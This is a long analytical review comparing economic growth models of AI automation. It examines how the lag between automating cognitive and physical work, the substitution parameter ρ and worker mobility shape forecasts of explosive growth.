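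Another objection in the same reply is that China, the comparison case, started from a much lower base. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. This objection applies less to an industrial explosion than to research. Rich countries have to invent new technology where China could often copy it, but robots that build more factories of an existing design would also be copying. According to the reply, growth would accelerate dramatically but temporarily, and would be unlikely to stay at 30%.

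### How the proponents' views have changed

Besiroglu began the debate with Clancy by putting the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and ended it by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. The review's "about as likely as not" is close to the middle of that range, and the review calls estimates below 20% unreasonably low. In 2021, Davidson estimated about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100. The review reports this as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but Davidson's figure includes the chance that such AI never arrives, so his conditional estimate would have been higher.

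Later work focuses more on the order of events. Davidson's 2021 scenario had robots that could do everything at once, whereas in *The Industrial Explosion* physical growth starts after the intelligence explosion and is slower at first. Erdil's 2025 forecast also put the large acceleration only after AI had spread through much of the economy. He and Besiroglu helped write GATE, which leaves out the robot costs that their review had listed as an open question. Working on GATE made Potlogea and Ho think explosive growth could happen in a wider range of scenarios, but they still think it is poorly calibrated to give it a probability below 1% or above 99% for this century.

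Robot production data don't yet settle whether growth will be explosive. Trammell and Korinek report that the supply chains for robotics and computer equipment showed little evidence in 2025 of machines driving a growth explosion. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of robotic arms was doubling only every eight years, far more slowly than production of humanoids.

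## Economists' models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Machines have been taking over tasks for at least 150 years, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones tried to reconcile these facts in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They concluded that what holds growth back is work that is essential yet hard to improve, however good an economy becomes at everything else. (Benjamin Jones later wrote the study of research budgets, and Charles Jones the weak-link papers.)

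Their model uses the CES function with ρ below zero. Each year machines take over a constant fraction x of the tasks that people still do. With plenty of capital, output per worker in the long run grows at

g = x / (1−σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks a year is enough for 2% growth. At Davidson's ρ of −0.5, which is a σ of two thirds, it takes only 0.7%. Steady automation can therefore go on for a century without growth speeding up. Growth explodes if machines do everything, in research as well as production. The model assumes x, so it can't show whether AI would raise it.

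### Jones and Tonetti's model

The paper by Jones and Tonetti explains x instead of assuming it. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms therefore automate a task when machines get good enough or wages rise far enough. Besiroglu argued against Clancy that scarce work becomes expensive and so worth automating. The leading skeptical model thus already includes this incentive.

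Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, or ρ at about −2.3, which makes the bottleneck much stronger than in Davidson's model or GATE. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms in the data could also automate more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of estimate for σ itself, so part of the disagreement about ρ is about how to interpret the same evidence.

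To fit the model, Jones and Tonetti used a history of automation generated by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how automated each task was in each decade. In American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, as about 1.7% of the remaining tasks were automated each year.

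The 81% is far higher than GATE's starting value of 10% because Jones and Tonetti count tasks that machines took over long ago, such as threshing grain, whereas O\*NET lists only tasks people still do. Much of the automation they count is therefore physical, done by machines such as combine harvesters and welding robots. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't separate physical tasks from others such as typing or booking travel, so it doesn't measure how fast physical work was automated.

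From this history they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Both figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

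### The simulated future

In the simulations, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this first with the trend in private business continuing, and then with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry, where automation took over about 4.2% of the remaining tasks each year.

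| | Past trend continues | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income only means that the equations break down, but growth would pass 30% before that point. The figures are also still changing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by one of Charles Jones's talks, cites a later draft that gives 13% growth in 2040 for the fast case.

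Each simulation has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks without ever reaching zero. If the past trend continues, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the fast case, however, whether people keep some tasks permanently determines whether growth explodes or fades.

The slow case is less secure than its flat path suggests. With the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for whether growth explodes instead:

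Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and the 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7%, Φ is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, so under this approximation the past speed of automation would be enough for an eventual explosion.

### How much of this is about physical work

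The model doesn't treat physical tasks separately. It ranks tasks only by how well machines do them compared with people, so the last tasks to be automated could be of any kind. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep for decades: calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A capable robot could do the rewiring and might help with the patient and the children, but it wouldn't negotiate the deal, and few people would pay to watch it play sport.

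Jones and Tonetti use Moravec's paradox to justify their assumption that firms first automate the tasks at which people are least productive. They need this assumption for their historical estimates. The paradox doesn't delay physical work in the paper's simulations.

They come closest to a physical lag in a side calculation. Suppose AI does all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, that this work is half of labour's two thirds of GDP, and that nothing else changes. Output rises by

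(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that becomes unlimited. With s at a third and σ at 0.3, the rise is about 19%. (The paper rounds it to 18%.) For software alone, at 2% of GDP, it is under 1%.

The value of ρ only partly explains why unlimited thinking raises output by just 19%. The formula also assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, find no other work. It is the ceiling from the start of this report without the extra factor for workers who change jobs. If everyone displaced took up the remaining human work, doubling the labour there, the same function would give a rise of 48% with today's machines. If the stock of machines doubled too, output would be 2.4 times as large.

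Charles Jones's published essay includes a version of this calculation. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that printed the essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour would free up half of the economy's inputs and again raise GDP by 19%. Because the share is larger than before but the gain is the same, the implied σ is 0.2 (ρ = −4), a value Bayesian Investor also reports. With a σ of 0.3, GDP would have risen by 35%.

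The model also allows for very large gains before the last tasks go. People now do 19% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list. If machines took over all but 5%, and became abundant, income per worker would be about 8.5 times what it is today, even if people got no better at the rest. What matters is how long that takes:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until people do 5% of tasks | Average growth of income per worker |
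|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in private business since 1950 | 79 years | 2.8% |
| 4.2%, as in the computer industry | 32 years | 7% |
| 16% | 8 years | 30% |

Explosive growth is possible even with the skeptics' own value of ρ, but automation would have to proceed about ten times as fast as it has since 1950. If the remaining tasks are mostly physical, most of that automation would depend on robots.

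### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It covers ten years and multiplies a short chain of numbers:

1. AI can affect about 20% of the work in the American economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years.
3. Doing so saves about 27% of the labour cost of those tasks.
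4. Labour is a little over half of the total cost.

The result is a rise in productivity of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers this estimate to roughly 0.53% because early experiments tested AI on fairly easy tasks.

The first step leaves out nearly all manual work, which counts as untouched by AI for ten years because the ratings behind the 20% measured whether a language model could speed up a task. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is an odd guide to how soon firms will automate office work. The method doesn't need a value of ρ because it calculates the gain from a small improvement as the saving multiplied by the task's share of costs. That works well for small changes but can't describe what happens when AI does most cognitive work.

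The forecast also predates AI agents that can work for hours on their own. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga object that it holds AI's abilities fixed, which makes it too low, and ignores regulation and the time firms need to adopt AI, which makes it too high. By their March 2026 ratings, 40% of American working time went to tasks that AI could already reason through and that involved no physical work and no professional or legal barrier. Putting that 40% into the chain gives about 6% over a decade, assuming that automating all of it is profitable.

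Aghion and Simon Bunel had already revised the inputs in 2024 and got 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's original estimate. Both revisions are around ten times his figure but still far below explosive growth. This method could hardly produce explosive growth while it leaves out physical work. Acemoglu has since written with the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson on five ways AI can affect labour. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga see this as a step towards separating the barriers that a single exposure score combines.

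### A sector for thinking and a sector for things

Kording and Marinescu represent the gap between cognitive and physical automation most directly. Their economy has two sectors:

Y = ( τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ )^(1/ρ)

P is the physical sector's output, I is the intelligence sector's output, and τ is the physical sector's weight. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the two. AI easily replaces people in intelligence tasks, but machines replace them only with difficulty in physical tasks.

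Their baseline elasticity of 0.6 makes ρ about −0.67. With unlimited AI, output depends on P alone. If the physical sector starts with 30% of income, close to their estimate of its size, output can rise to about six times its starting level, before counting the workers who move into that sector. If it starts with 54%, the top of the range for physical work's share of American pay, output can rise to 2.5 times its starting level. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work wages jobs*, Marinescu says of wages and output, "They just flatten out."

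Wages depend on how fast AI capital grows. If it stays fixed while AI takes over more kinds of intelligence task, wages first rise and then fall as workers crowd into the physical sector. If it doubles every six months, wages keep rising until some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, then level off. Investment in physical capital also helps wages, because it gives workers who move into the physical sector more to work with.

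The model has no equation for better robots, so it gives no date for the end of the plateau. Kording and Marinescu justify treating the physical side as nearly stationary by comparing prices. The price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. That is a fall of roughly 5% a year, which would halve the price every 13 years, and the decline has been slowing. If robot prices are falling by 40% a year, as Goldman Sachs estimated more recently, a model with a stationary physical sector would be out of date within a few years. Treating the sector as stationary is reasonable for describing the start of a physical lag, but not for forecasting how long it lasts.

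Their direct evidence that extra intelligence stops helping is mixed. They note that people with very high IQs aren't proportionately more successful, but each of those people still has one pair of hands and the same hours in a day as everyone else, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adding a billion workers. They also cite surveys in which chatbots saved workers a few percent of their time, but those surveys predate most of what AI agents can do. Computers and communications technology are a better comparison, because they became vastly cheaper over decades yet never added more than one percentage point to yearly growth.

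The four models compare as follows:

| Model | ρ | Slow tasks | Speed of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Any value below 0 | A shrinking share, of any kind | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year |
| Jones and Tonetti | −2.3 | 19% of tasks in 2023, of any kind | 1.7% or 4.2% of the remaining tasks a year at first, then rising |
| Acemoglu | Not needed | About 80% of work, including nearly all manual work | Under 5% of all work in ten years |
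| Kording and Marinescu | −0.67 | The physical sector, about 30% | The user chooses for intelligence tasks; physical tasks stay as they are |

### What history shows about bottlenecks

Skeptics argue that when one thing becomes cheap, people end up spending more of their income on everything that didn't. Their best example is computing. Jones points out that a person today has about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s but is nowhere near that much more productive. Payments to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% of American business income to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computers became widespread, which is what a σ below 1 predicts.

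This is good evidence about ρ, since cheap thinking may resemble cheap computing. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because ordinary computers can do only a limited range of tasks and AI keeps adding to them.

Capital's share of income has moved the other way, rising from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023, so human tasks haven't absorbed a growing share of spending overall. Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that better machines push capital's share down, while automation pushes it back up by giving machines more tasks. They calculate that capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing if automation had stopped in 1950. The skeptics' pattern therefore holds for tasks that stay unautomated, and many tasks would stay unautomated during a long physical lag.

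A second historical argument is that new technologies raise productivity slowly at first. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the steam engine added only 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years in the nineteenth century, and 0.38% a year for the next 20. Such delays come mostly from slow adoption and would occur even if tasks were easy to substitute.

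Driverless cars are a more relevant example for physical work. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, organised a famous race for them in 2005. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Waymo now provides over 450,000 paid rides a week in more than 15 cities, and that a warehouse robot at Amazon succeeds at 98% of its tasks for an estimated $10 to $12 an hour. Some physical tasks evidently stay unautomated for decades and are then automated within a few years, a pattern that a single average rate of automation does not show.

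### Where the two sides disagree

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide largely to disagreement over how seriously weak links constrain growth. Part of that disagreement is about parameters. One is the value of ρ, which is only −0.65 in GATE and partly explains why its bottlenecks are weaker than Jones and Tonetti's. Another is how many displaced workers find useful physical work, which accounts for the difference between the 19% and 48% rises above. Better data could narrow the disagreement over both, and neither requires a view about robots.

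The other dispute is about how long people remain necessary, and ρ matters much less to it. Bayesian Investor argues, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor predicts robots that match a typical person at general work by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor interprets Jones's slow case as putting such robots in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference.

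That is probably right about the source of the disagreement, but the prediction allows too little time to build the robots once they can do the work. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If each replaces four workers, a year's production at that rate would replace at most about 1% of the world's workforce, so people would keep doing these tasks for some time after robots could do them.

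Rising wages could end the lag in physical automation even if robots don't improve. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, a robot that replaces one worker for $1 million becomes worth building once the economy has $500,000 of other capital per worker, if capital receives a third of income. If such a robot can be built at any price, growth eventually makes it profitable. Skeptics can accept this logic, which firms in Jones and Tonetti's model also follow, and still expect automation to take decades.

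The effect of the lag also depends on which physical tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines but can't fully replace people in producing what consumers buy. The stock of machines then grows rapidly even if services such as childcare aren't automated. Consumption can share in that growth in one special case, where σ is exactly 1 for consumer goods. If capital has a one-third weight in producing those goods, 60% annual growth in machines raises consumption by 20% a year. If σ is below 1, human work continues to limit consumption even as the stock of machines grows rapidly. Wiring and pipe-laying therefore matter more to an industrial explosion than nursing does, though nursing may have a greater effect on how people live.

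*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a new model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that disagreement among the experts they surveyed came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress. This is consistent with a dispute about weak links, but doesn't establish which kind. Two people who agree on when AI will master cognitive work can still expect very different growth if one thinks robots will follow in two years and the other thinks thirty.

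## How much the results depend on the physical lag

Most of the models have no input for the number of years between cognitive and physical automation. Someone who expects robots two years after cognitive automation would enter the same settings in Davidson's simulation or in GATE as someone who expects them thirty years after, and would get the same forecast. The table lists what each model uses instead, and whether a different lag would change its main result. It includes Matthew Barnett's estimate for remote work, from Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*.

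| Model | What stands for physical work | Value | Reported result | Does the result change with the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Tasks that only capital can do | 50% of production, 30% of chip research | Median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Hardly, though the output forecasts would |
| Bara | Extra computation per hour of work | Ten million times as much as for cognitive work | Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, physical work after 92 | The lag is the result |
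| GATE | Nothing separate | 10^36.5 FLOP for all tasks | Over 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated | The model has no lag to change |
| Barnett | Work that isn't remote | 66% of tasks | Output doubles, or grows more than tenfold | No, robots never arrive |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Robots that build robots | Doubling about once a year | Tenfold rise from AI-directed labour, then yearly doubling | Only the date of the yearly doubling |
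| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nothing separate | Robots cost nothing | Explosive growth about as likely as not | Only its date |
| Korinek and Suh | A tail of harder tasks | Varies by scenario | 18% growth if machines eventually do every task | The date, and how far wages fall first |
| Jones and Tonetti | The last tasks machines take over, of any kind | 19% of tasks in 2023 | 2.5% growth in 2075, or infinite income before 2060 | Not for 75 years in the slow case, but before 2060 in the fast one |
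| Acemoglu | Work that AI doesn't affect | About 80% | Productivity up 0.7% in ten years | Not if the lag outlasts the decade |
| Kording and Marinescu | A physical sector | About 30% | Output and wages level off | No, the plateau has no end |

Much of the apparent disagreement between a doubling of output and growth of 30% a year comes from comparing different periods. Barnett, Acemoglu, and Kording and Marinescu describe an economy that does not yet have robots, while Erdil and Besiroglu describe one that does.

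### The same economy for every model

A fairer comparison assumes the same economy for every model. Suppose that 60% of all work is physical, a reasonable guess for the world as a whole, and that people do all of it while AI does the other 40% in unlimited amounts. None of the authors runs exactly this case, but the results follow from the production function that most of them share. If displaced workers move into physical jobs, Davidson's formula gives the largest possible rise in the labour input, the combined work of people and AI. If they can't move, the formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives it instead.

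The table repeats the calculation for a physical share of 30%, the lowest that the American pay data support, and 80%, the upper limit for the world. In each cell, the first number is for workers who move and the second for workers who can't.

| ρ | Where it comes from | 30% physical | 60% physical | 80% physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Top of GATE's range | 1,372 / 412 times | 21 / 12.9 times | 3.8 / 3.1 times |
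| −0.5 | Davidson | 37 / 11 times | 4.6 / 2.8 times | 2.0 / 1.6 times |
| −0.65 | GATE's default | 21 / 6.4 times | 3.7 / 2.2 times | 1.8 / 1.4 times |
| −2.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 5.6 / 1.7 times | 2.1 / 1.2 times | 1.4 / 1.1 times |
| −5 | Bottom of GATE's range | 4.2 / 1.3 times | 1.8 / 1.1 times | 1.3 / 1.0 times |

The top row depends heavily on the assumption that automated work is unlimited. If each automated task gets only a hundred times as much work as each physical one, the 21 in the middle column drops to 6.6, while the 3.7 drops only to 3.5 and the rows below it barely change. A realistic range with 60% physical work and workers who can move is therefore about 2 to 7 times.

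The middle column shows why the skeptics' numbers are much lower than Epoch AI's. Jones and Tonetti's ρ without worker movement gives a rise of 1.2 times, and GATE's defaults give 3.7. Switching only to GATE's ρ increases the result from 1.2 to 2.2, and allowing only worker movement increases it to 2.1. The two assumptions therefore explain about equal parts of the gap, although economists argue far more about ρ.

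The free movement of workers probably deserves more of that argument. The *GATE* paper calls it a relatively aggressive assumption and cites research on large economic shocks, such as the rise of Chinese imports, which typically finds that workers have considerable trouble changing sector, occupation or region. Free movement always multiplies the ceiling by one over the physical share of work. It matters most when that share is small, because more displaced workers are then available to help with each physical job.

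These are ceilings on the labour input. In GATE, output rises by the same factor only if the stock of buildings and machines grows in proportion. With today's stock, a 3.7-fold rise in the labour input would raise output 2.3-fold. (GATE's limit of 2.8 times for a pause at 40% automation is lower than 3.7 because GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated.)

### An elasticity of exactly 1

The ceiling exists only because ρ is below zero. Bara sets it at exactly zero, an elasticity of 1, and gets a very different economy. Output during the lag is

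Y = (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

where β is the weight of physical work. With no growth in the number or productivity of physical workers, output grows at 1−β times the growth rate of computing power. In Bara's numerical example β is 0.5, so output grows about 10% a year for the whole 80-year lag. Computing power rises ten-million-fold in that time, and output rises by the square root of that, about 3,200-fold. With ρ at −0.5, the same lag would allow at most an eightfold rise.

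In the common example, where physical work has a weight of 60%, Bara's equation can even produce explosive growth without robots. If computing capacity doubles every ten months, output grows 39% a year even though people still do all the physical work. This result is hard to believe, because it means that adding software can always make up for a fixed number of plumbers.

The share of income that physical workers keep also depends on the elasticity, as Bara acknowledges. Bara finds that they keep a constant half of income until machines replace them, after which labour's share falls to zero. With ρ below zero, their share would instead rise towards all of income as cognitive work became abundant. Bara's conclusion that physical bottlenecks protect labour income holds in both cases.

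### How fast output reaches the ceiling

If capital keeps pace, a 3.7-fold rise in output means annual growth of 30% over five years, 14% over ten or 7% over twenty. The physical lag limits how far output can rise, but whether growth is explosive along the way depends on how fast AI takes over cognitive work.

Growth would speed up as AI automates tasks, then stop when the automation ends. If AI takes over 4% of all tasks each year for ten years, output grows 11% in the first year and 18% in the last, because each further task removes a larger part of the remaining bottleneck. If the same automation takes five years, growth passes 30% in the fourth year and stops a year later.

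Growth can be faster when a smaller share of work is physical. With GATE's ρ, if 30% of work is physical, growth averages at least 30% as long as AI finishes the cognitive tasks within about 12 years. That limit falls to about five years if 60% of work is physical, and two years if 80% is.

Davidson's forecasts imply average growth both above and below 30% a year. His takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and output in the common example can still triple after that point. Growth averages 30% a year if the tripling takes about four years. His simulation's median takeoff of 2.9 years implies 45% a year, and its 90th percentile of 12.5 years implies 9%. However, these figures cover only the time AI takes to become capable of the work, and businesses would take longer to adopt it.

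### Lags of 2, 10 and 30 years

Suppose cognitive automation takes ten years and nothing else raises output until the lag ends. After that, output doubles every three years, the slowest of Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy.

| Lag | Output on the plateau | Average growth until the lag ends | Output 20 years after automation begins | Output after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.7 times | 11% | 23 times | 2,400 times |
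| 10 years | 3.7 times | 7% | 3.7 times | 370 times |
| 30 years | 3.7 times | 3% | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |

The plateau has the same height in every row, but the second acceleration begins at different times. With a 30-year lag, growth averages 3.3% a year over the 40 years, close to the world economy's recent rate, even though the first ten years would feel revolutionary. The largest figures in the last column are arithmetic and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy allow about a hundredfold rise in output without gains in efficiency.

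A very short lag would not play out as neatly as the first row shows. Building 100 million robots would take 4 to 11 years on most of the paths based on Denain and Rivière and others, so a two-year lag would probably be followed by several more years of slow growth. Accountants also can't become electricians in two years, so the plateau would be closer to the 2.2-fold ceiling for workers who don't change occupations. With a 30-year lag, most of the accountants could retire and their children could train as electricians.

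A long plateau wouldn't be flat either, because AI would keep improving technology. Suppose that productivity normally rises 1% a year and that AI makes research four times as fast. Four is Benjamin Jones's upper limit when AI does three quarters of researchers' tasks and equipment stays the same. If capital keeps pace, output grows about 6% a year, which multiplies it by 1.8 over ten years and by 6 over thirty, more than the original boom did. This estimate assumes that ideas don't become harder to find, so it is on the optimistic side.

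Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are more pessimistic. They calculate how much productivity growth would have been lost if automation had halted in past decades, which resembles a physical lag. The losses are at least 87% across private business, at least 57% in car manufacturing and at least 20% in the computer industry. If these figures are roughly right, a pause in automation would leave the economy as a whole nearly stagnant, while a few industries with fast-improving machines kept growing.

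### Ranking the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The starting case assumes 60% physical work, a ρ of −0.65, ten years of cognitive automation and a ten-year lag, after which output doubles every three years. Output reaches 3.7 times its starting level before robots arrive, and 37 times after 30 years.

| Assumption | Range | Output before robots | Output 30 years after automation begins |
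|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time once the lag is over | 4 years to 1 year | 3.7 times | 21 to 3,700 times |
| Length of the lag | 30 years to 2 years | 3.7 times | 3.7 to 230 times |
| Duration of cognitive automation | 20 years to 5 years | 3.7 times | 3.7 to 120 times |
| Physical share of work | 80% to 30% | 1.8 to 21 times | 18 to 210 times |
| ρ | −5 to −0.2 | 1.8 to 21 times | 19 to 220 times |
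| Displaced workers move | No or yes | 2.2 to 3.7 times | 22 to 37 times |
| Capital keeps pace before robots | No or yes | 2.3 to 3.7 times | 23 to 37 times |

Which assumptions matter most depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. For the first ten years, the length of the lag makes no difference, and the physical share and ρ matter most. The physical share should probably rank slightly above ρ, because the top of ρ's range requires an implausible amount of AI. After 30 years, the three assumptions about timing matter most, because a few extra years of doubling change the result more than any plausible difference in the ceiling.

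The doubling time comes first partly because its range is wide. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates one year, which requires people to reinvest nearly everything, while four years corresponds to Korinek and Suh's 18% growth. But even a narrower range of two to four years would give 21 to 117 times, about as large an effect as doubling or halving the lag.

### Published sensitivity analyses

No published analysis varies the physical lag by itself, since neither the GATE website nor the website for Davidson's model has a setting for it. Several analyses test other assumptions in the ranking.

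Jones and Tonetti recalculate the gain from unlimited cognitive work at different elasticities, assuming that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. Output rises by 14% at an elasticity of 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. The elasticity also accounts for most of the spread in Barnett's results for Epoch AI. Both sets of results confirm that the height of the plateau depends heavily on ρ. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that Barnett assumes the tasks people can do remotely are largely the tasks AI can automate. In the common example, an error in that assumption would change the physical share, which affects the plateau as much as ρ does.

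The GATE results seem to contradict this, since Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerated massively even with much stricter bottlenecks between tasks. But automation never pauses in those runs, so they test ρ only in an economy without a physical lag.

Their tests also report the effect of worker movement on growth only in combination with two other restraints, so we can't tell how much it matters by itself. They do report effects on investment separately. Making research less rewarding barely changed how much GATE's planner invests in AI at the start, while adding uncertainty about how far automation can go cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Doubts about robots could therefore slow cognitive automation too, by making investors more cautious about AI as a whole.

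Davidson reran his simulation with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, which sped up cognitive automation. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full cognitive automation moved from 2043 to 2034. In the common example, the shorter takeoff would raise average growth before robots from 45% a year to 89%. Davidson ranks the training requirement and the FLOP gap as the most important inputs, which is consistent with timing mattering here.

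If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider FLOP gap makes takeoff slower but also makes it end earlier, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner. A modeller who widens the gap to slow cognitive automation may therefore make the physical lag begin earlier.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a case in which people keep 3% of tasks forever, which amounts to an endless lag for those tasks. At the past pace of automation, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, so a forecaster who expects slow automation can ignore the physical lag.

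Extending these tests with GATE requires care when bottlenecks are strong. The *GATE* paper warns that a ρ very far below zero, or very close to it, can make the calculation unstable, and that too small a FLOP gap can make automation jump. In its guide to the website, Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly. If the result then changes a lot, that would suggest a fault in the solution.

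Nobody has tested what happens if people want particular goods that only human physical labor can provide. In a discussion of *On not feeling the AGI*, a commenter objected that GATE in effect has a single consumer good, so Baumol effects can arise between production tasks but not between the goods people buy. The common example has the same limitation. A household in it could have 3.7 times as much of everything, including nursing and home repairs, even though the number of people available to do that work would have risen by at most two thirds.
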